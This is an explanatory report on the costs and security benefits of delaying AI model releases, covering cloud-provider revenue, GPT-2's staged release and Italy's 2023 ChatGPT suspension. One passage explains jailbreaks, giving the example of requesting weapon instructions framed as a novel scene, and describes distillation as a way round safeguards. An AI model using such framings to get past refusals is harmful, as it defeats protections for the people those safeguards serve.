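# Delaying the Release of Advanced AI Models: What It Costs and What Security It Buys

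## What delaying an AI model means

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working software. Delaying a model means keeping people from using it for some time, even though its developer has built it or could build it. Developers sometimes choose to do this, and governments sometimes order it. The usual reason is that a model good at finding weaknesses in software can help criminals break in as well as help engineers fix the weaknesses. Delays mainly affect frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and sell access to businesses, governments and the public.

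### How a model reaches its users

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a text model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, which comes first and needs the most computing power, and post-training, which refines what the model can do and how it behaves.

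Inference means running the finished model, as when computers in a data centre summarise a contract for a lawyer using a chatbot. By the time a model is ready for customers, its developer has already paid to train it. A delay at that point recovers none of that money, and it holds back the customer revenue that was meant to pay for the inference computers.

Most frontier models, including those behind ChatGPT, reach people through hosted access. Users send questions to servers run by the developer or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) and receive only the answers. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machines. OpenAI released gpt-oss this way in 2025, and the smaller of its two versions fits in 16 gigabytes of memory (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

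*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed through staged, hosted, programmatic and downloadable to fully open. As access becomes more open, outsiders can study and audit the model more thoroughly, but the developer can do less about misuse. A host can monitor for risky behaviour, limit the number of requests and cut off users, but nobody can recall a downloaded file. In 2022, Stability AI tried to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, offering a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. The wait before release is therefore the developer's last period of control over an open-weight model, whereas a hosted model can still be taken offline after release.

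### Four kinds of delay

News reports use the one word for four different decisions.

A developer can postpone training, which takes away nothing customers already have because the model does not yet exist. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes a recent example in which Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and kept its current models on sale. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026), the company also put off some product launches, so the headlines about "a delay" covered both the training and the launches.

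Postponing release is different because the model is finished and could be earning money. The release delay is the time between when a model is ready for customers and when they can use it, whoever imposes the wait. For instance, the US government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July 2026.

Developers can also limit release to chosen users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected government and technology partners so that they could find and patch weaknesses in their own systems. When the chosen users are defenders of computer systems and the public gets access later, the interval is a defender-first window. Only people outside the chosen group experience a release delay, but they may include defenders who would have made good use of the model.

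Finally, a suspension withdraws a model that customers are already using. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline for about three weeks in June 2026 after a US government order. Unlike a postponed release, a suspension interrupts work that people have built around the model. It also protects less than an equally long delay before release, because attackers keep whatever the model has already produced.

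### Why access is hard to limit

The ability that prompts a delay is nearly always dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from beginning to end. Mozilla used the same model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox web browser.

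Developers would rather separate the two uses than withhold both, and they try to do this with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm. When Claude Fable 5 came back on sale, for example, Anthropic blocked some cybersecurity questions and sent them to an older, weaker model. A jailbreak is a way to get a blocked answer anyway. If a chatbot refuses to give instructions for making a weapon, a user might ask for a scene in a novel in which a character explains the steps.

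Distillation is a more lasting way to get around safeguards. A company sends many questions to a rival's hosted model and trains its own model on the answers, copying much of the ability into a system the first developer does not control. Both methods require only the ability to question the model. Before release, outsiders cannot do this unless they steal the weights or borrow a login from someone with early access. Denying them this access is the main benefit that a release delay offers and safeguards cannot.

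### GPT-2 and the idea of staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but delayed releasing the full model for fear that people would use it to fabricate news, impersonate others or automate spam. It instead published a version that was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. In May, OpenAI named this policy "staged release" and published a version with 355 million parameters. It released a version with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

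OpenAI staged the release by size, giving the public the small versions while selected universities and other partners examined the large ones. The term "staged release" now also covers opening a single model to successively larger groups of people.

In February, OpenAI wrote that other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also replicated it that month. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its timetable, to give other developers a complete test case.

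Researchers did learn some things during the nine months. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

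OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, which is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous.

GPT-2 was a research project that OpenAI did not sell, so delaying it cost OpenAI almost no revenue. The feared harm was a flood of fake text. The models that developers hold back in 2026 have paying customers waiting, and some can break into networks.

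### The ledger of costs and benefits

Much the same entries recur whenever someone holds a model back, though their sizes vary enormously.

| Entry | Who feels it | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs** | | |
| Lost sales | Developer, cloud providers | Revenue missed during the wait |
| Idle capacity | Developer | Payments due for unused computing |
| Lost user output | Customers | Work undone, or done with a weaker model |
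| Weaker incentives to invest | Investors, later customers | Spending plans cut or moved |
| Defenders without tools | Software maintainers, organisations under attack | Flaws left unfound |
| Ground ceded to rivals | Developer, its home country | Customers who switch and stay away |
| **Benefits** | | |
| Time to patch | Everyone who runs the software | Fixes installed before attackers have the model |
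| Time to improve safeguards | Developer, the public | Jailbreaks closed |
| Attackers kept waiting | Potential victims | Time until attackers find another route |

Several of the costs of delay are smaller than they first appear. Developers sign compute commitments, which usually require them to pay for computing power whether or not they use it, so a delay can leave them paying for idle machines. But they can often use those machines for research or older models, and only the capacity that remains idle is a loss. Customers waiting for a new model generally still have the previous one, so the lost user output is only the difference between what they could produce with each. Sales may also be postponed rather than lost. If a business buys in September instead of July, the developer loses two months' revenue, though it loses much more if the business signs a long contract with a competitor.

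A delay's effect on investment depends less on its length than on whether anyone could have foreseen it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that governments that intervene should use a stable and transparent process, because ad hoc decisions discourage investment. The article gives no figures for this, and it discloses that its publisher's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models. It also predicts that countries that see the US government restrict a model will build their own or buy elsewhere. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues more broadly that a developer that declines to build may leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in being allowed to build, but the essay also argues for slowing down.

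Delay hurts users and defenders because restricting the spread of a model impedes beneficial uses along with harmful ones, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. In security, the same months that give a chosen group of defenders time to patch its systems leave all other defenders without the model.

Time to patch is valuable because defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. An attacker must find a flaw, turn it into a working attack and strike. According to Landolt and colleagues, a defender must find the flaw, write a fix, test it, distribute it and then wait for people to install it, which many do slowly. If both sides receive a powerful new model on the same day, attackers will tend to finish first. Holding the model back from everyone does not correct this, because defenders gain a head start only if they get access early.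 They can take general precautions, such as replacing old equipment, without the model.

The benefits of delaying a model are harder to measure than the costs. Lost revenue appears in a company's accounts, but there is no record of the attacks a delay prevented, and the people who would have been harmed do not know it. Estimates of the benefits therefore rely much more on tests, modelling and judgement than estimates of the costs do, and a lack of evidence for a benefit is only weak evidence that there was none.

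### When a delay lasts too long

Withholding a model protects people only from attackers who cannot get the same ability elsewhere. A substitute is any other model or route that gives someone roughly that ability. Commey lists the main routes: developing a model independently, stealing the weights, distillation, buying access through an intermediary, and waiting for a competitor or a foreign company to release something similar. As more people find one of these routes, the delay slows fewer attackers.

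Substitutes for a delayed model arrive because copying its abilities gets cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. She calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widespread an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society can prepare. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, uses an economic model to reach a similar view, that controls on a dangerous ability can weaken even if the policy never changes, because more actors can afford to acquire it over time.

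During a delay, the developer still pays for computing every month, while customers go without the model and some leave. A delay has lasted too long once another week costs more than the protection it provides is worth. Suppose defenders need ten weeks to repair the software that a withheld model could be used to attack, and a competitor publishes an equally capable open-weight model in week twelve. Ending the delay in week three would defeat most of its purpose, because few of the repairs would be in place. By week twenty, the repairs would be finished and any competent attacker would have the competitor's model, so further delay would add very little protection for its cost.

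Software security has long used a similar arrangement. A researcher who discovers a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes it after a deadline, customarily 90 days, which gives the manufacturer both time and pressure to fix it. There is no standard period for withholding an AI model, because the right length depends on how fast defenders work and how soon substitutes appear. Mathematical models can relate these two quantities, but nobody knows them in advance.

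The benefit of a delay rarely disappears entirely. Skilled, well-funded attackers find substitutes first. Commey distinguishes them from opportunists, who would misuse a cheap, accessible model but will not go to much trouble to get one. A delay can still restrain opportunists after it no longer restrains a foreign intelligence service. A substitute also has to be good enough at the particular task, and a model that finds software flaws may be poor at carrying out an intrusion without human help.

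Toner's argument covers only misuse by people, not the danger that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Unlike with misuse, extra time to correct an untrustworthy model keeps its value as substitutes spread, because a competitor's release does not make that model safer, though the commercial cost of waiting still rises. According to Rojas, Anthropic said it postponed its training run partly to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, and partly to guard its weights better against theft.

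## How cloud providers earn money from AI models

Part of the commercial cost of a delay falls on companies that did not build the model, mainly the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that wants to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, can buy it from Anthropic or through the cloud provider that already runs the bank's databases.

A cloud provider can earn money from Claude in four ways. It takes a fee on sales through its marketplace, and it rents Anthropic the computers that run Claude. If it owns shares in Anthropic, it gains when they rise in value. Claude may also attract customers who then spend more on storage, databases and other cloud services. A delay reduces the fees first, and these are small compared with the rent and the gains on shares.

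Anthropic's accounts show these streams in unusual detail because the company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and US law required it to describe its finances and risks in a public prospectus for investors. Anthropic filed the first public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added third-quarter results on November 2. Reuters had obtained a confidential draft in September. Some of the figures below changed between versions.

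### Fees on marketplace sales

A cloud marketplace works much like an app store for business software. The cloud provider bills the customer, deducts its fee and passes the rest to the seller, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains. Anthropic gives up part of the price to reach businesses that already have an account with the cloud provider.

Marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). It was 44% for the first nine months of 2026, which implies a drop to about 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales still grew, from an average of about $3.9 billion a quarter in the first half to about $6.8 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic's direct sales grew faster.

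Reuters used the draft prospectus to calculate what the cloud providers charged. According to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, customers bought about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's services through Amazon and Google in 2025, and Anthropic paid about $351 million in distribution fees, or about 16 cents per dollar of those sales. The sales figure fits the public filing, which reported 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, since $2.16 billion is 47% of that.

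The 16 cents is an average for 2025, and the rate may have changed since. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. If the rate stayed the same, the cloud providers earned about $1.25 billion in fees in those six months, more than three times what they earned in all of 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 through a provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). On some partner sales, OpenAI records only the portion it keeps. Applying a 16% fee to reported marketplace revenue therefore works for Anthropic, but would understate what cloud providers earn from OpenAI's sales.

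### Computing rented to the developer

Anthropic pays the cloud providers far more in rent than in fees. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Some of that went to other suppliers, but Anthropic has promised the three large cloud providers at least $276.2 billion over the next decade.

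| Cloud provider | Minimum payment | Contract period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| Total | $276.2 billion | | about $34 billion |

Sean's yearly averages assume even payments, but the actual payments will depend on when the cloud providers deliver the machines. The total was about $269 billion in the October filing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the total rose a week later because Anthropic raised its commitment to Google from $114.5 billion. Across all suppliers, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

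Cloud providers report such promises to investors as backlog, which is contracted revenue for services not yet delivered. Amazon reported a backlog of roughly $578 billion for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, at the end of September 2026. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of that backlog, so Anthropic's ability to pay matters a good deal to Amazon.

OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by capefearadvisors that draws on leaked accounts.

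### Shares and other cloud spending

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. Rijo reports that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from this investment than from its advertising business, one of the largest in the world. Such income is mostly a rise in the shares' estimated value, and Amazon receives cash only if it sells them.

Shortly before the share sale, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%. Anthropic (2026) announced that Google, Microsoft and five other companies together bought $26.0 billion of additional shares at the public offering price of $83. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading (Stan, 2026), giving the seven buyers a paper gain of about $4.4 billion.

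These holdings make the cloud providers more sensitive to investors' opinion of Anthropic than to a few weeks of its sales. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in September, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), another Chinese account of the draft prospectus. At that valuation, Amazon's projected stake would be worth about $294 billion, and a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon $2.9 billion on paper. A short delay would cause a loss that large only if investors took it as a sign of longer delays.

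Spending that a model attracts to other cloud services is the hardest revenue stream to measure. A company that uses Claude to answer questions about its sales records may move those records to the cloud provider that hosts Claude, then pay for storage, security and a database there. But its database bill does not show whether it moved because of Claude. The provider might lose some of this business if a model is delayed, particularly from companies choosing a provider for the first time. Existing customers are unlikely to move their databases elsewhere because a new model is a few weeks late.

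### Investor, supplier, seller and competitor

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." They own shares in Anthropic and sell Claude, so they gain when Claude succeeds, but they can also gain when a Claude release is late because they develop or sell rival models.

The arrangement also gives cloud providers information about Anthropic's business and some control over it. They can see its prices and contract terms, and Anthropic warned investors that this knowledge could affect how much computing they allot to it and how hard they promote its models. They also handle much of its money. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which was due to come through Amazon and Google.

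Amazon and Google have little formal power over Anthropic as shareholders, because their shares generally carry no vote. A company belonging to Anthropic's founders controls 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A cloud provider that wanted Anthropic to release a model sooner or later would have to rely on persuasion or on its position as a supplier to Anthropic and a seller of its models. Amazon did have a part in the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

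### What a delay costs in fees

A simple calculation gives the approximate size of the fees that cloud providers lose when a developer postpones a model:

lost fees = daily sales × marketplace share × fee rate × sales uplift × days of delay

The sales uplift is the percentage by which the new model would have raised the developer's sales. Only this extra revenue is lost during a delay, because the older models remain on sale.

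An illustrative calculation starts with Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. Marketplaces accounted for 48% of that, or about $43 million, and a 16% fee on those sales gives the cloud providers a combined $6.9 million or so a day. If a withheld model would have raised sales by 10%, each day of delay would cost them about $690,000, and an 18-day delay would cost about $12 million.

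The uplift is a guess, and the lost fees are proportional to it. The table shows the lost fees for other uplifts and for delays of 18 days, six weeks and 90 days.

| Sales uplift | 18 days | 42 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 million | $15 million | $31 million |
| 10% | $12 million | $29 million | $62 million |
| 25% | $31 million | $73 million | $155 million |

An uplift well above 10% is possible. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 47% between the second and third. Some of that growth presumably came from new models, but some also came from new customers and heavier use of existing models.

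The half-year average also understates Anthropic's sales by June. Its revenue rose from $4.731 billion in the first quarter to $11.555 billion in the second, or about $127 million a day in the second quarter. At that rate, the 18-day example costs the cloud providers about $18 million instead of $12 million. In the third quarter, Anthropic sold about $184 million a day, which raises the cost to about $21 million even with the lower marketplace share of 40%.

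These sums are small for companies of this size. Even if every Claude model disappeared from the marketplaces for 18 days, the cloud providers would lose only about $124 million in fees at the first-half rate, or $213 million at the third-quarter rate.

In the 18-day example, Anthropic's sales fall by about $162 million, 13 times the fees the cloud providers lose. Its profit falls by less than its sales, because it pays no fees on the lost marketplace sales and doesn't have to pay to run the model for those customers.

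Customers will make some of these purchases later, but not all. A company that wanted Claude to answer its customers' questions in July won't pay for those answers in August. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. A delay therefore affects Anthropic's revenue faster than it would if most customers paid a fixed subscription.

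### Why a short delay barely affects committed payments

The contracts with Google and Amazon contain a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum it promised. Amazon's contract allows cancellation only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Microsoft's allows it for a breach by Microsoft, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

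Under these terms, Anthropic owes its minimum payments to the three cloud providers even if a model is late. Those payments average $34 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion over 18 days, which is more than 130 times the $12 million of fees in the example.

A delay can still reduce spending above the minimum. For example, if Anthropic postponed renting extra machines for a launch, the cloud provider would lose that business unless another customer rented them.

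Construction delays threaten cloud providers' income more immediately than model delays do. Providers earn revenue from customers' commitments only as they build, power and hand over each block of capacity. Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the computing capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Limits on exporting computing can also do more direct harm than a late model, because they may stop a provider from selling to a foreign customer at all.

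### When delays are long or frequent

The value of a developer's promise to pay a cloud provider depends on its ability to pay. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under all its commitments in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. But it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then raised about $117.6 billion, before costs, from its public offering and the accompanying private sale. Losing $162 million of sales in an 18-day delay would not affect its ability to pay Google or Amazon.

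Much longer delays could make a difference, because Anthropic's bills are fixed but its customers can leave. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or stop with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must increase its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and listed government action among the risks to its business. A delay of a few weeks slows that growth slightly, but a delay of a year could send customers to competitors that have released better models, reducing Anthropic's revenue just as larger bills fall due.

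The cloud providers' investments could make the problem worse. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If a long delay caused Anthropic to miss such targets, it might lose some of this funding while also losing sales. Google would then have less money at risk, but its customer would be less able to pay for the computing it had promised to buy.

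Several short delays can also cost as much as one long one. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months, each new model raises sales by 10%, and a government reviews each one for three months before release. Customers would be one model behind for half of every year. At Anthropic's first-half rate, the cloud providers would lose about $126 million in fees a year. The estimate leaves out any customers who switch to a competitor whose models face no review.

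Lower expectations of this kind would affect new contracts before existing ones. The minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft run until 2033 and the one to Amazon until 2036. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing not included in its $895.4 billion total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If Anthropic came to expect regular release delays, it would have reason to promise less in new contracts. It might also use Microsoft's late deliveries to cancel capacity it no longer needed.

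The same expectations matter when a cloud provider decides whether to build a data centre. It must pay for land, power connections and chips before it earns anything, and the chips lose value as better ones appear. A data centre that is ready three months before customers can use the model it will run earns less over its life, unless another user takes the space. One unexpected delay of 18 days would hardly change the decision, but a rule that added three months to every release might lead the provider to build less, build later or ask the developer for a larger minimum payment.

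### Sales and capacity that stay with the cloud provider

The calculation of lost fees assumes that customers who cannot buy the delayed model buy nothing instead. Some will buy another model from the same marketplace. If half of the lost sales in the 18-day example went to other developers' models at the same 16% fee, the cloud providers' loss would fall from $12 million to $6 million.

Google could gain from a delay because it sells its own Gemini models. At a 16% fee, Google earns $16 when a customer spends $100 on Claude through its marketplace, but it keeps the full $100 if the customer buys Gemini instead. Google would therefore need to win only $16 of every $100 in delayed Claude sales to replace its lost fees, plus enough to cover the cost of running Gemini for those customers. However, Google's shares in Anthropic would lose value if customers switched permanently.

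Customers may also choose a much cheaper model. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, says some open-source models are as good "without the price tag." Rogers was talking about high prices, but a delay gives businesses another reason to try the alternatives. When a customer replaces $100 of Claude with $20 of a cheaper model, the cloud provider earns a smaller fee. If the customer runs an open-weight model on machines rented from the provider, the provider collects rent but no marketplace fee.

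A delay can also free computers that other customers want. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it told investors cost significantly more than similar computing under multi-year contracts. That was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Such prices suggest that a cloud provider with spare machines could rent them out again quickly, perhaps for more than the original customer was paying.

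The cloud provider can do this only if the machines are free, and Anthropic may use its reserved capacity for research instead. Kahn's figures indicate that Anthropic already spends several times as much on computing for research as on serving customers. It could also cancel some of its expensive short-term rentals, which would shift part of its loss from the delay to the companies that rented it the machines. Their loss would depend on how many other buyers were waiting, so the same delay would cost them more if the supply of chips caught up with demand.

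## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

Users also lose out when a model becomes unavailable, but no company reports their losses to investors. The best measurements of these losses come from Italy, where users lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023. Because the interruption came without warning and affected only one country, researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere in Europe. Economists call this a natural experiment because a policy happened to divide people into two groups, much as a planned trial would.

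The regulator acted to protect privacy, not to prevent cyberattacks, so the case provides evidence about the downsides of a suspension but very little about its security benefits.

### The order and its grounds

On March 30, 2023, the president of Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer questions without processing what its users type, and on March 31 OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain how it would comply. It risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

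The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that a data breach had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details ten days before the order.

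The authority, Garante Privacy, offered in its press notice *ChatGPT* to lift the restriction if OpenAI made a list of changes by April 30. OpenAI added age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28.

### Programmers' output

Programmers are unusually easy to study because many work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every change. Three papers use these records. Kreitmeir and Raschky published first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while the suspension was still in force, and later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) challenges the 2024 paper's conclusions using data from a much longer period.

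| Analysis | Developers | Italy compared with | Main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 | Austria, France | Two working days before and two after |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |

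All three use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy. If activity fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in France over the same days, the estimated effect of the suspension is a drop of 6 percentage points. This removes the effect of events common to all the countries, such as a shared holiday, but not the effect of other events in Italy alone.

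The 2023 paper's best-known finding, that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days, refers only to releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a usual level of about 2.4%. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, showed no significant effect, and neither did any measure for developers who listed no organisation. The fall in releases had disappeared by the third working day, and a program released two days late still reaches its users.

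In the larger sample, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on overall output, but Italian developers were about a third less likely to close an issue (a bug report or request attached to a project) on a given day. Developers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the suspension, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

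Beginners may have improved because ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting their time. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky also say the chatbot may simply have been a distraction. The improvement shrank within days.

Bonabi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They found that Italian developers' combined total of new projects, saved changes and proposed changes fell by 6.4% during the suspension. The total fell by 15.2% for the quarter of developers with the newest accounts and did not change significantly for more experienced developers. In the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, the newest developers' total was still about 8.5% below its earlier level, though this estimate is less certain.

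Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the suspension, though this estimate is uncertain too. After ChatGPT returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more than before the suspension. Bonabi and colleagues count this increase as a benefit of access, but the developers already had access before the suspension. They may instead have been catching up on postponed work.

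Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the periods studied, since software development runs in cycles longer than four days. However, they found an even larger fall of 8.7% in the first week of the suspension alone, so the longer period cannot be the whole explanation. The two teams also define a beginner differently, and Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, not how much. That measure would miss a programmer saving eight changes instead of ten, which Bonabi and colleagues would count as a fall. Yet Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they count every action, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

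On this evidence, the average loss was between zero and several per cent, and it is unclear whether beginners gained or lost. The records also exclude companies' private code, and the number of changes is a poor measure of their value.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Unlike GitHub activity during the suspension, share prices also depend on what investors expect to happen later. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares 228 Italian companies with 228 from the UK and the rest of the European Union, matched by industry, size and profitability. It classes information and professional-services companies as highly exposed to generative AI, because the technology could do or speed up many of their employees' tasks.

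Over the four weeks, shares in the exposed Italian companies performed 8.7% worse than expected from a comparison with other European companies. Other definitions of exposure gave similar figures. Smaller and younger companies also did about 7% worse than larger and older ones, perhaps because a cheap chatbot had been helping them compete. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly.

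More than half of the 8.7% gap reflects gains that exposed Italian companies missed rather than a fall in their prices. In the rest of Europe, exposed companies beat less exposed ones by 4.7% in the same weeks, so the estimates imply that exposed Italian companies trailed other Italian companies by only about 4%. The timing also makes the cause less certain. In a simpler comparison within Italy, exposed companies fell behind by 1.5% in the first three days and by 5.5% over the whole suspension, so other news had time to affect their prices.

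Four weeks of lost work also cannot explain a loss this large. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. If the suspension did cause the gap, investors must have been worried mainly about what regulators would do next. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that uncertainty about regulation may have done lasting damage to investors' confidence.

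*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version published in a journal two years later, focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the share-price result. Analysts provide a cleaner test of lost output because some who cover Italian companies work in Italy and others work abroad. Both groups follow the same company news, but only those in Italy lost ChatGPT. In the 2023 version, which covered 177 analysts and 112 companies, Bertomeu and colleagues found that analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely than their foreign counterparts to issue a forecast. The 2025 version adds that the suspension made forecasts less accurate.

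### How users got round the block

OpenAI identified Italian users by their internet addresses, which are easy to disguise. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a person's traffic through a computer in another country, so the traffic appears to come from there. Tor, a free network run largely by volunteers, hides addresses by passing traffic through several computers in turn.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs and used Tor without the suspension. On the first working day of the suspension, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on a scale from 0 to 100, and over the week they averaged about 21 points above it. The number of people connecting to Tor through unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and firewalls to recognise, rose by about 10%, while ordinary Tor connections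 barely changed.

Searching for a VPN does not prove that someone used one to reach ChatGPT, and the figures cover all Italian internet users, not just programmers. But the timing of the searches fits the brief fall in releases. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested in 2023 that developers lost two days partly because they were busy finding a way round the block.

Not everyone could use a VPN to get around the block. Many companies forbid VPNs on their computers, so a freelance programmer could get back to ChatGPT more easily than a bank employee. Bertomeu and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts' reports showed less use of AI during the suspension, so the block did reduce use among some professionals. National blocks like this most affect people who follow the rules, which an attacker willing to break into a network is unlikely to do. A worldwide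 suspension, such as that of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, leaves no foreign version to reach through a VPN.

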